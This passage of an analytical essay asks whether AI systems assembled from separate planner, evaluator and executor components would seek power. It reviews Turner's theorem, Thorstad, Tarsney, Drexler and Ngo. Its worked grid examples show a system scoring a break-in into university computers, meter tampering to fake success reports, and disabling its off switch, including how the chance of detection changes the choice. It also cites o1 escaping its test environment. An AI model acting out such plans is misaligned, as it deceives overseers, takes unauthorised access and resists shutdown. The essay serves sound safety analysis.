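Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) uses another pizza example, in which David and John value five toppings as follows.

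| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function can represent their joint choices. Anchovy would need the same utility as mushroom and the same utility as pepperoni, because the pair won't swap it for either one or either one for it. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but both John and David prefer pepperoni.

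Wentworth had overlooked that the members could make a contract. John could agree to give up his veto some of the time if David did the same. Suppose this moves 10 outcomes in every 100 from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy stays as common as before, so the net effect is to move 10 outcomes from mushroom to pepperoni, and David and John each gain 0.1 on average. If one kind of offer comes up more often than the other, they can adjust how often each gives up his veto until as many outcomes move to anchovy as away from it. Such contracts benefit both members until the pair's choices fit a single utility function, so a committee of this kind has a reason to become one agent.

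The argument is informal, and *Why Not Subagents?* lists several gaps in it. It assumes that David and John expect the same offers. It also assumes that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, although a designer who set the terms in advance could do the thinking for them. A committee that refuses to make contracts misses a gain but never suffers a certain loss, so a weaker form of Wentworth's original point still holds. Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. The reply is that if the economists are right, somebody could make money by arranging the missing contracts.

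The reply also works only if the members can bargain. AlphaGo's value network and the chain's earnings predictor cannot make agreements. General language models that exchange messages perhaps could, if the scaffolding let them change the veto rules. Someone who gives components vetoes to stop a system from pursuing one objective too single-mindedly should therefore prevent the components from changing those rules.

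### Goals, plans, awareness and means in different places

All of these tests require someone to say where the system begins and ends, which is hard when the goals, awareness, planning and means of acting come from different systems. One person usually has all four, but people often divide them. A patient who follows a doctor's advice supplies the goal and carries out the treatment, while the doctor supplies the diagnosis and the plan. If the patient is in a coma, he supplies only the goal, through wishes he expressed earlier, and the doctor does everything else. An employee who builds a website from a brief can plan the work and deal with problems without knowing why the company wants the site.

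AI systems can fill any of these positions. A chatbot might supply the plan while its user supplies the goal and acts on the answer. The chatbot alone might then fail all three tests, though the chatbot and user together would pass them. A firm can also buy planning or labour from others, and it is unclear whether a contractor then belongs to the agent or to its surroundings.

Developers may also find it hard to separate planning from goals cleanly. People can plan for goals they don't share, as a homeowner does when he imagines how a burglar would get in. But a human adviser's own motives may distort his advice, and it is an open question whether developers can train a strong general planner without giving it some aims of its own.

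### Whether the label matters

If two systems would do the same things in every situation, they would cause the same harm, whatever we call them. Carlsmith accepts that one could discuss AI catastrophes without mentioning agents or objectives. But one would then need some other reason to expect behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Suppose a regulator bans the chain of shops from opening abroad. If the chain chooses plans for their effect on earnings, it will move to the next most profitable plan, and the regulator should think about what that is. If the chain only follows a fixed rule that happened to suit last year's conditions, it may not look for another plan. The two systems could have identical records before the ban, but a causal test could already tell them apart. The result would be useful even to someone who refused to call either system an agent.

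The label has more direct consequences for responsibility. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible, partly because the law did not treat the company as a responsible agent. List expects similar gaps with AI. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are built to act as moral agents, which requires more than pursuing goals, or if someone has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral agency is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds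 for holding the group responsible.

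## Whether an assembled planner would seek power

The usual argument for power-seeking starts with an agent whose objective would be easier to achieve with more power. The argument can also apply to an assembled planner, even if no component has the objective or wants power. It requires only that a plan for gaining power scores higher than the alternatives, and that the system carries out the plan with the highest score.

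### A worked decision

Suppose a storm has cut power to a town, and the assembled system that runs the electrical grid has until morning to find a switching schedule that restores it without overloading other lines. Success is worth R points. With its own computers, the system has a 0.5 chance of finding a schedule in time. Breaking into a nearby university's computers first would raise the chance to 0.8, but the system would lose 1 point for the time and effort.

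The evaluator multiplies the chance of success by R and subtracts 1 if the plan includes a break-in. The direct attempt scores 0.5R, and the attempt with a break-in scores 0.8R − 1. The attempt with a break-in therefore scores higher when R exceeds about 3.3.

| R | Direct attempt | Break-in first | Chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Direct attempt |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Break-in |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Break-in |

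In this calculation, computers have value only because they raise the chance of success, and the same would be true if the points stood for tumours found or parcels delivered. The claim that power helps with most objectives therefore also applies to a system in which no single component has an objective.

The calculation leaves out the risk of getting caught. Suppose engineers notice the break-in with probability q and stop the system before it can restore supply. The break-in then scores 0.8(1 − q)R − 1. If q is 0.25, the break-in scores higher than the direct attempt only when R exceeds 10. If q is 0.375 or more, it never scores higher, however large R is, because it succeeds no more often than the direct attempt. Monitoring changes the system's choice only if the evaluator includes the chance of detection in its scores. Otherwise the system will still choose the break-in, and the engineers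 will have to catch it.

### What each component has to know

The planner must be able to propose the break-in but doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good. The evaluator must predict that extra computers raise the chance of success, but it needs no information about how to break into anything. If it predicts 0.5 for both plans, the break-in scores 0.5R − 1, which is always lower than the other plan's score. The prediction doesn't have to be accurate. When R is 10, any prediction above 0.6 for the break-in gives it a higher score than a plan predicted at 0.5. The executor must be able to carry out the plan. The measurer needs no information about the plan, although its reports could later train the evaluator to predict that the system does better on nights when it has more computers.

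The evaluator might have learned from old records only that schedules computed on more processors succeed more often, without any representation of ownership or permission. Whether it would also rate a plan more highly for using stolen processors probably depends on how the planner describes the plan.

Engineers can therefore stop the break-in at several places, for example by not connecting the executor to outside networks. But they could inspect each component separately and find little to worry about, because the planner only occasionally writes a bad idea and the evaluator is correct that more computers would help.

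### Rare proposals and large searches

Suppose that only 1 in 1,000 of the planner's proposals involves a break-in. If the proposals are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.10 for a hundred proposals, 0.63 for a thousand and 0.95 for three thousand. One such proposal is enough, because the evaluator will then select it. A system that considers a thousand proposals could therefore choose a break-in on most high-stakes nights.

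Real proposals are often not independent. For example, the planner might suggest break-ins only when the description of the situation mentions the university's computers, which happens on 1 night in 100, and on those nights 1 in 10 of its proposals might be a break-in. The average rate is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that a thousand proposals on a given night include a break-in is now only about 1 in 100. Generating more proposals that night hardly raises the chance, although the system will still encounter such a night eventually.

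A second evaluator could reject unlawful plans. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is a break-in and the evaluator misses 1 break-in in 100, then 1 proposal in 100,000 is a break-in that gets past it. A search of 1,000 proposals would find at least one of these about 1 percent of the time, but a search of 100,000 would find one about 63 percent of the time (again assuming independence). Engineers who test the evaluator on a small search may therefore overestimate how well it will work in a large one.

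### A theorem about keeping options open

The worked decision is one example with convenient numbers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a more general result. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A *reward function* gives each state a number. A policy is optimal if no other policy collects more reward, where later rewards may count for less.

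They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there, across many possible reward functions:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that can only stay switched off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

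Turner and colleagues define what "most" goals favour by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. Suppose an agent can end up in one of three states, called Off, A and B, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign them, and Off gets the 3 in two. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid being switched off. With 99 alternatives to Off, it would avoid Off in 99 percent of the assignments. More generally, their theorem shows that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

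The theorem concerns only what a policy does, so it makes no difference whether one network or four components produce it. But the policy must be optimal. If the grid system's planner never proposes a break-in, the system may miss the best plan, and then the theorem doesn't apply to it. A system whose components can veto one another may not be maximising any single reward function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the result to policies that come within a fixed margin of the best possible value. A system that considers more plans will usually come closer to the optimum, so the amount of search matters here too.

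Turner and colleagues name further limits. Real-world agents usually observe only part of their situation, and designers try to choose good reward functions instead of picking them at random. The theorem also doesn't establish that powerful agents take power from others, and the claim that they would tend to gather resources at others' expense is a conjecture.

Turner also cautions, in a note on an article by Jacob Stavrianos, that a reward signal adjusts a system during training rather than acting as an incentive, so the system may not end up pursuing reward. The gap between the signal and what the system pursues is narrower for an assembled planner with an explicit evaluator, because the evaluator's score is not only a training signal but also what the scaffolding uses to choose a plan every time the system runs.

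### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, builds on Gallow's distinction between power being useful and agents pursuing it. He points out that the argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point where humanity permanently loses control. He accepts that money would help him with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

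The worked decision can include such scruples as a penalty D that the evaluator subtracts for breaking in. The system then breaks in only when 0.3R is more than 1 + D. With a penalty of 20, R would have to exceed 70. So Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power doesn't determine what a system will do. But somebody has to include the penalty in the score, and a fixed penalty won't prevent the break-in if R is large enough.

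Thorstad also discusses an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent allocates resources among regions of the universe. The agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if the resources are more useful elsewhere. In the grid example, the university is such a region, because the cost of 1 covers only the system's own effort, not the harm to the university. The agent will even strip a region it does care about if the gain exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad replies that the designers choose how much weight each region gets, and the model gives no reason to expect them to give people too little. This seems fair, although designers can also forget a region, as the grid's designers might forget the university.

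His objections to Turner's theorem are more technical. One is that it proves the wrong thing, since an agent can avoid shutdown without trying to take over the world. Another replaces the Off state in the earlier example with what he calls Dreamland, ten connected states in which the agent harmlessly counts sheep. Once in Dreamland, it can never leave. There are now twelve possible end states, ten of them in Dreamland, so most assignments of rewards send the agent there. Taken seriously, this means designers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But if we think a sensible agent would treat all ten states as much the same, then counting states was never a good guide to whether it would avoid being switched off.

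Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. Likewise, if engineers have carefully chosen an evaluator's scoring rule, the fact that a rearranged rule would favor seeking power doesn't show that the evaluator could easily have had that rule.

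I think the last two objections seriously weaken the counting argument, but the worked decision doesn't depend on counting. In that example, a single scoring rule written for an ordinary purpose favours the break-in. To apply Thorstad's criticism there, one would have to show that designers will reliably include the right penalties.

He also argues that stories about dangerous AI often feature an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is some reassurance about a single language-model agent. But an assembled system could easily combine wisdom and foolishness in this way, because one component's understanding need not affect the score another gives a plan. The planner might be a language model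 that can explain why breaking into the university is wrong, yet lists the plan because it was instructed to list every option. An evaluator that predicts only whether supply returns would still rank that plan first.

Designers can also easily avoid this, if they think of it, by having the evaluator score moral acceptability as well as effectiveness. Scoring only effectiveness would be risky, because Anthropic found teams of AI agents reaching less ethical but more effective solutions.

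### A weaker claim that survives

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original idea without Turner's assumptions about rewards. He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* the agent can bring about from it, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some others. An agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra power extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small enough loss or risk to get it. The break-in is a trade of this kind, with a loss of 1.

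An assembled planner with a single score fits this theory fairly well. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, and the grid's selection rule does that among the plans it considers. But he also treats the agent's goals as random and says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like that, so Thorstad's point about designers still stands.

Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dislikes the fourth is certain to get one it likes from the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance from the second. An agent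 that wants only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it from the first position and a 1/2 chance from the second. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent is trying to do, so engineers need to know the scoring rule before they can predict which kind of access a system will seek.

The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It is much weaker when the agent has many strong competitors, because trying to gain power is then risky and closes off other options. An assembled system that runs one town's grid is in the second situation.

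### Power among several agents

Whether one agent's power comes at another's expense depends on their goals. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all willing to go along with any topping one of them suggests. Each has complete power over the order without having taken it from the others. *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* reports a proof that power, in Turner's formal sense, is scarce in games where one player's gain is always another's loss. For games where all players receive the same payoff, it reports only a partial result, which suggests that power is not scarce.

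Components that share one score resemble players with the same payoff, so they have little reason to compete. But the builders may have trained the components on different scores, such as how often the system accepts the planner's proposals and how accurate the evaluator's forecasts are. *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) applied Turner's measure to simulations with more than one agent. Agents whose final goals did not conflict still tended, on average, to compete over useful positions, though Harris limits this finding to the settings studied. If the finding holds more widely, it is a reason to expect some competition over computing time inside an assembled system, and between the system and people whose goals it doesn't share. None of this work treats several components as a single agent and measures the power of the whole, which is what the grid example would require.

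### When the evaluator scores the wrong thing

So far the evaluator has scored what the engineers wanted, a town with electricity. But often it will score a *proxy*, something easier to measure that usually goes along with the real aim. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top when released. It learned to turn the red brick on its end and let it fall. Another system had to minimise the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

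An assembled planner can make the second kind of mistake through its measurer. Suppose the evaluator was trained on the measurer's reports, so it predicts whether the measurer will *report* that supply has returned. The planner now proposes a third plan, which is to make the direct attempt and also alter the meters to show a working supply. This costs 1 and makes the probability of a good report 0.99, while the probability of real success stays at 0.5. With R at 10, the scores are as follows.

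| Plan | Score by reported supply | Score by actual supply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Break-in first | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Alter the meters | 8.9 | 4.0 |

Measured by reported supply, altering the meters is better than the direct attempt once R exceeds about 2, so it becomes worthwhile at lower stakes than the break-in does. It is never worthwhile when measured by actual supply. The evaluator could not have learned to tell the two measures apart in training, because reported and actual supply are the same until someone interferes with the meters.

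Altering the meters can lead to power-seeking, though it isn't power-seeking in itself. If the evaluator scores reported supply over the coming year, plans that stop engineers from repairing the meters will also score well. Separating the roles offers some protection, because engineers can deny the executor access to the measurer. A second set of meters that reports only to the engineers would also reveal the tampering.

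A resource can also become the proxy. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. An evaluator could make the same error if most of the successful plans in its records used a lot of computing power. It might learn to score computing power highly for its own sake, and the system would then gather it without calculating what it was for.

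Thorstad thinks these examples prove little about advanced AI, because the systems in them were very simple and a language model would not make the mistake of hoarding keys. This objection is weaker for assemblies, because their evaluators may be as simple as the agents in these examples. But he is right that none of the examples comes close to a system trying to disempower humanity.

### Switching off a system with no unified self

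A planner doesn't need a sense of itself to resist being switched off. Turner's theorem doesn't assume one, and neither does the worked decision. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that engineers will switch the grid system off during the night, ending its attempt to restore supply. The direct attempt then succeeds with probability 0.375. Disabling the off switch first lowers the score by 1 but restores the probability to 0.5, so it is the higher-scoring plan when 0.125R is more than 1, which means R is more than 8. To score the plans this way, the evaluator only has to predict that the system won't finish the schedule if it is off.

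This gives the system a reason to protect the work, but not any particular component. It might let engineers replace the planner and the evaluator every hour, as Cursor replaced its agents at the start of each cycle, and still favour plans that keep the project running. Engineers who tested each component for reluctance to be switched off might therefore find none.

Switching off an assembled system is also less clear-cut. Tarsney's argument for survival is that a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. But if engineers switch off only the planner, the executor may continue with the last plan it received. If they switch off only the executor, the system can no longer act but can still rank plans. Engineers therefore need to know which component to stop, and the system can interfere only with the switches that its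 plans take into account.

Designers could remove the incentive by having the evaluator score every plan as if the system would certainly carry it out. The evaluator would then ignore the chance of shutdown, just as Drexler's recommended adviser ignores the chance that its client will refuse. The direct attempt would score 0.5R again, and disabling the switch would only lower a plan's score. But the system would plan badly whenever shutdown was likely. Designers could instead give shutdown a high score. Thorstad notes that Turner's theorem allows for an agent that ranks being switched off as the best outcome.

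### Whether a bounded task limits the appetite for power

Drexler's point about bounded tasks is a more general reason for optimism, because such a task gives a system no reason to acquire resources without limit.

The worked decision mostly supports him. With R at 5, the system breaks into the university because doing so raises the score from 2.5 to 3. Its chance of success is then 0.8, so raising it to 1 would add only 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. A second break-in that also lowered the score by 1 could not improve the total, so the system stops well short of taking over the world. At an R of 3, it would not have broken in at all. A bounded task limits how much power is worth taking, but that amount can still be more than zero.

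The bound also has to be low. If the designers set R at a million to strongly discourage failure, raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 is worth 900 points, and the deduction for a great deal of power-seeking might be smaller than that. A different selection rule would help more. If the system chose the plan with the smallest deduction among those with at least a 0.5 chance of success, it would make the direct attempt whatever R was. But if the designers required a 0.7 chance, it would break in, because no honest plan was that likely to succeed.

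Repetition causes another problem. Suppose each storm is worth only 1 point, so that a break-in for a single storm loses 0.7. If the access lasts, it adds 0.3 for every later storm, so the total becomes positive by the fourth storm. A system that scores each task separately would not count those later gains, whereas one that adds up the whole winter would. Drexler's argument therefore requires that tasks be scored separately, which depends partly on how far ahead the system plans.

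Limits on means, by contrast, don't depend on R. An executor that can only open and close switches cannot break into a university's computers, however high the plan scores, but it could still cut the power to the engineers' control room.

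## Whether narrow components lower the risk

If every component were as limited as an executor that can only open and close switches, connecting them might be a safe way to build very capable AI. Drexler argues at length for a similar view in his 2019 report.

### AI as a set of services

A *service*, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a person or another program. Translating a letter and steering a car are both services. Large services use smaller ones. For example, a car that takes spoken directions needs speech recognition, vision and route planning. Drexler calls his model *comprehensive AI services*, meaning a growing set of services that could eventually perform any task, including developing new services.

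The set of services is general, although no single service has to be. If a client wants something that no existing service provides, some services interpret the request and propose designs, and others train and test a new system. Drexler thinks general intelligence is this ability to develop new abilities, and he treats "comprehensive" in his model as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

A typical service has a bounded task, limited resources and limited time. A translation system takes in a text, returns another text and stops. Developers who score it on both quality and cost will push it to use its knowledge of the world only for translating, and collecting extra computers would make it worse at its job. Drexler therefore expects the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list to hinder most services.

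Like Carlsmith, he distinguishes what a system can learn from what it can already do, and he points out that AI developers routinely separate the two. They can keep the released version fixed while a central process collects experience from many copies and trains a successor, so a narrow component doesn't have to become more general as it works.

Drexler's most ambitious example is AI research itself, which he describes as many loosely connected tasks, such as inventing training methods, running benchmarks and designing chips. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can automate these too, and progress could become very fast without any system modifying itself. In the older picture, one agent repeatedly improves its own program and soon far surpasses people. By 2017, programs were already searching for better network designs, though people still had to define which designs to search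 through. In Drexler's view, automated research could produce a self-improving agent but doesn't need one. He also sees little reason to want one, because AI services could already do whatever it offered.

Drexler grants that the services would bring many risks. Someone could use them to build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody probably will build AGI unless others actively prevent it. The services could also help criminals, disrupt employment and privacy, or please people while harming them. Organisations that use the services may seek power even if the services do not. He also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he sees no sharp boundary between agents and other systems. A system deliberately built to make as much money as possible would be a particularly difficult case. The chain of shops, whose components jointly pursued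 earnings, is a small example of such a system.

### What specialisation gains and costs

Carlsmith discusses specialisation as a way to make AI systems safer, even those that plan and have strategic awareness. A system that excels at one kind of medical research but cannot hack, persuade or invest would be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and much less dangerous. Developers can also optimise a specialist more heavily, which is why the camera in a phone is worse than the best separate camera. A less capable system is also easier to predict and correct, and it has more reason to cooperate with people because an attempt to overpower them would probably fail.

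The grid example shows how much this last point can matter. Breaking into the university's computers raised the chance of restoring supply from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowered the score by 1, so it was worthwhile if success earned more than about 3.3 points. Now suppose the executor's break-in attempts succeed only one time in three, and a failed attempt has no further consequences. The chance of restoring supply after an attempt is then ⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.6, so with the same objective, the attempt is worthwhile only if success earns more than 10 points.

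Carlsmith weighs these gains against several drawbacks of specialisation. Specialised robots may be useless after a factory changes its product. Many separate systems can cost more to create and store than one general system. A single assistant is easier to deal with than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Some tasks, such as designing a good railway system, provide too little data to train a specialist on them directly. The cheapest way to automate such tasks may be to train a general system first and then specialise it.

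Specialised AI systems are hard to coordinate, which is a drawback for the firm that uses them but also provides some of the safety. Carlsmith warns that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems can act as a quite general agent. A firm that coordinates its systems well may therefore lose some of the protection it wanted from specialisation.

A single narrow skill can also be dangerous on its own. A system that is very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely without being able to do anything else well. Carlsmith gives similar examples of systems that can design a virus, control weapons or manipulate voters. How much specialisation reduces the risk therefore depends on the speciality. An assembled system gains a dangerous ability if just one component has it, and the planner can propose using that ability without having it itself.

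### Tasks that do not divide neatly

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) objects to Drexler's services model, arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He agrees with much of the model. He expects AI services to be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do.

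Ngo's main doubt is whether complex work divides into separate tasks. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote, so it is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. A system could still have internal parts, but he thinks it would be uncompetitive if people had to specify, or even understand, what each part did. Systems that learned a whole task at once were already outperforming systems with hand-designed stages. If the parts divide the work in ways that nobody understands, calling them services doesn't make them safe, since we could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service.

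AlphaGo is some evidence against Ngo's doubt, since it beat the European champion even though people chose how to divide it into a policy network and a value network. But Go has exact rules and a clear result, and understanding an argument doesn't, so the doubt is more serious for the open-ended work that would give a system real influence.

Even if the work can be divided among services, something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo calls this an overseer, and in an assembled system it would be the orchestrator. It would need broad knowledge of the world, considerable planning skill, and enough time to carry out complex plans. If it were goal-directed, it could use the other services to pursue its own goals. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version can compete.

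A hundred narrow services under one general orchestrator are much like a general agent with a hundred tools, so we should look for safety in the orchestrator as well as in the services. The narrowness of the services limits what the orchestrator can do, but not what it tries to do. Replacing the orchestrator with a fixed script would remove that problem, but the system could then handle only the tasks its programmers anticipated.

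Ngo nonetheless thinks that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent pursuing unbounded goals. He doubts that the safer design would last, because he expects that someone will eventually build unified agents that overtake it.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

A firm may start with people linking its AI services and later remove them. Ngo sees no reason for a firm to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one system's advice or another's execution of it. Without the executive, the services merge into one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

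Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this pressure is very general. He takes his idea of a tool from Holden Karnofsky, who later co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky's tool calculates which action would score best and shows the answer to a person, as a map program does when it suggests a route. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Because only the last step differs, turning the tool into an agent may take very little programming.

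The economic part of the argument is that as AI gets faster, human approval accounts for a larger share of the delay. Suppose a decision takes two seconds, one for the AI's calculation and one for a person's approval. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds, nearly all of it spent on approval. Removing the person would then make the process about a hundred times faster, whereas at the start it would only have doubled the speed.

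People can also start to make the results worse. In the computer-assisted chess tournaments Gwern describes, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the players mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Drexler thinks this pressure is weak for the decisions that matter most. Steering a car or fighting a battle requires speed, but higher-stakes strategic decisions usually allow more time and rest on advice that people can evaluate. A grid company could let software open a switch within milliseconds and still require an engineer to approve the plan for the whole night. This answer is reasonable for a few large decisions, but less convincing for a firm that makes thousands of medium-sized ones, or for directors who can no longer tell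 good advice from bad. Carlsmith also notes that human involvement may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the system does.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. An agent can decide which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next, much as a medical trial can stop early when its result is clear. He offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

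Many of the actions he lists, however, take place inside a computation. A network can usefully choose which part of a photograph to examine without a model of what power would bring it. Drexler could also assign the choice of data to a separate service. This part of the argument gives us reason to expect more planning inside components, but little evidence about whether they would seek power. The economic part is more worrying because, if it is right, people will connect planners to executors.

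Two shorter arguments support the same conclusion. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that must find the best plan within its owner's resources. Since the tool is one of those resources, and a very capable one, the best plan may be to use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* presents this as a fairly weak argument, and the owner would still have to accept the plan. *Aren't AIs just tools?* observes that AI companies are trying to build agents anyway, because their customers want them. It also argues that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and cites OpenAI's model o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

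### Predictors with no goals of their own

Developers could respond by designing a very capable predictor without agency, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025 with *Scientist AI*. Their system would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it, without aiming to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. They suggest using it to speed up scientific research and to guard against dangerous actions by AI agents that other people build.

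The aim of explaining instead of imitating matters because a predictor of human writing can produce plans and threats by predicting what an ambitious person would write. Gwern considered hidden planning inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, could play the part of an agent. A system that states how probable a claim is, and never predicts what someone would say next, should avoid this problem.

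But suppose the grid's engineers connect such a predictor to a planner. A short program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each proposed plan is to restore supply, subtracts any penalties and carries out the plan with the highest score. If success is worth 10 points, the system chooses the break-in, as before. The predictor gives undistorted estimates and has no goal, but the system that uses it to evaluate plans does have one. The more accurate the predictor is, the better that system will plan.

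The engineers could use the same predictor to prevent the break-in. The program would also use it to estimate how likely each plan is to involve using computers without permission, and discard any plan with an estimate above 1 percent. But anyone with unrestricted access to the predictor could leave this check out.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the related worry that language models used as planning tools could make later agents dangerous sooner by giving them a ready-made ability to plan. It suggests that researchers should perhaps develop agents faster and planning tools more slowly, so that agents arrive before the tools become too good. This recommendation assumes that people will build influential agents regardless. Following it would also delay the predictors that might help check those agents.

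### What general language models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, when it was natural to imagine developers training a new model from scratch for each service. Developers now more often start with a *foundation model*, which has been trained on a broad range of data, and adapt it to particular tasks with further training or written instructions.

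Some invented figures show why. Suppose training a specialist from scratch costs $10 million, while a foundation model costs $500 million plus $100,000 for each task. For 50 tasks, the specialists cost $500 million and the foundation model $505 million. From the 51st task onwards, the foundation model is cheaper, and each further task adds $100,000 instead of $10 million.

Foundation models weaken the services model as a prediction. Automation might come in a large jump once a good enough foundation model exists, instead of spreading from one task to the next. Only a few firms could afford to train such models. Many components would also be built on the same model and might share its faults, so a second evaluator could miss the same unlawful plans as the first.

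In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology was now providing translation, summaries, conversation and computer code. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt one model to many focused roles and get cheaper, more reliable performance in each. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be safer or more valuable than an equally capable arrangement of task-focused agents. By then he had developed that arrangement into what he calls the open agency model.

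He also conceded that the success of language models significantly weakened his claim that one general system would be more complex than a set of services, though he didn't think this was decisive. He said that general agents seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent. His reply therefore makes a stronger case for the usefulness of focused roles than for their safety, since a general model in a focused role still has its other abilities.

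### Which kind of narrowness prevails

Smaller models cost less to run. If a firm spends $2 million to produce a small model for one task, and each use costs a tenth of a cent less than using the general model, the small model pays for itself after two billion uses. A bank that checks every card payment might reach that number, but a law firm that reviews a few hundred contracts would not. Small models can also perform better. By 2023, researchers had trained small task-specific models that outperformed much larger general ones at particular tasks.

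These costs suggest that components with repetitive work will become narrow by ability, while those with varied work will stay general. In the grid system, the measurer does nearly the same thing every minute, so a small model would suit it. The planner has to deal with situations nobody foresaw, and an orchestrator for many kinds of task would need even more range. The firm therefore has the least reason to narrow the components that decide what the system will try.

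The three planners described earlier fit this pattern. AlphaGo and CICERO used components narrow by ability to play board games, while general language models filled every role in Cursor's software projects. Three examples are too few to show how common each kind is, but together with the costs they suggest that in 2026 most components of systems assembled for open-ended tasks are narrow by assignment. Components narrow by ability remain useful for tasks such as predicting protein shapes.

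### Why the difference matters for safety

Carlsmith compares controlling an AI system's circumstances to hiring a contractor called Bob. Bob wants money for himself, but this need not be a problem if his client pays him for his work, keeps him out of the company's bank account and can rely on the law to deter theft. But Bob might get into the account anyway if he were a much better hacker, and the law would deter him less if he were better at avoiding detection.

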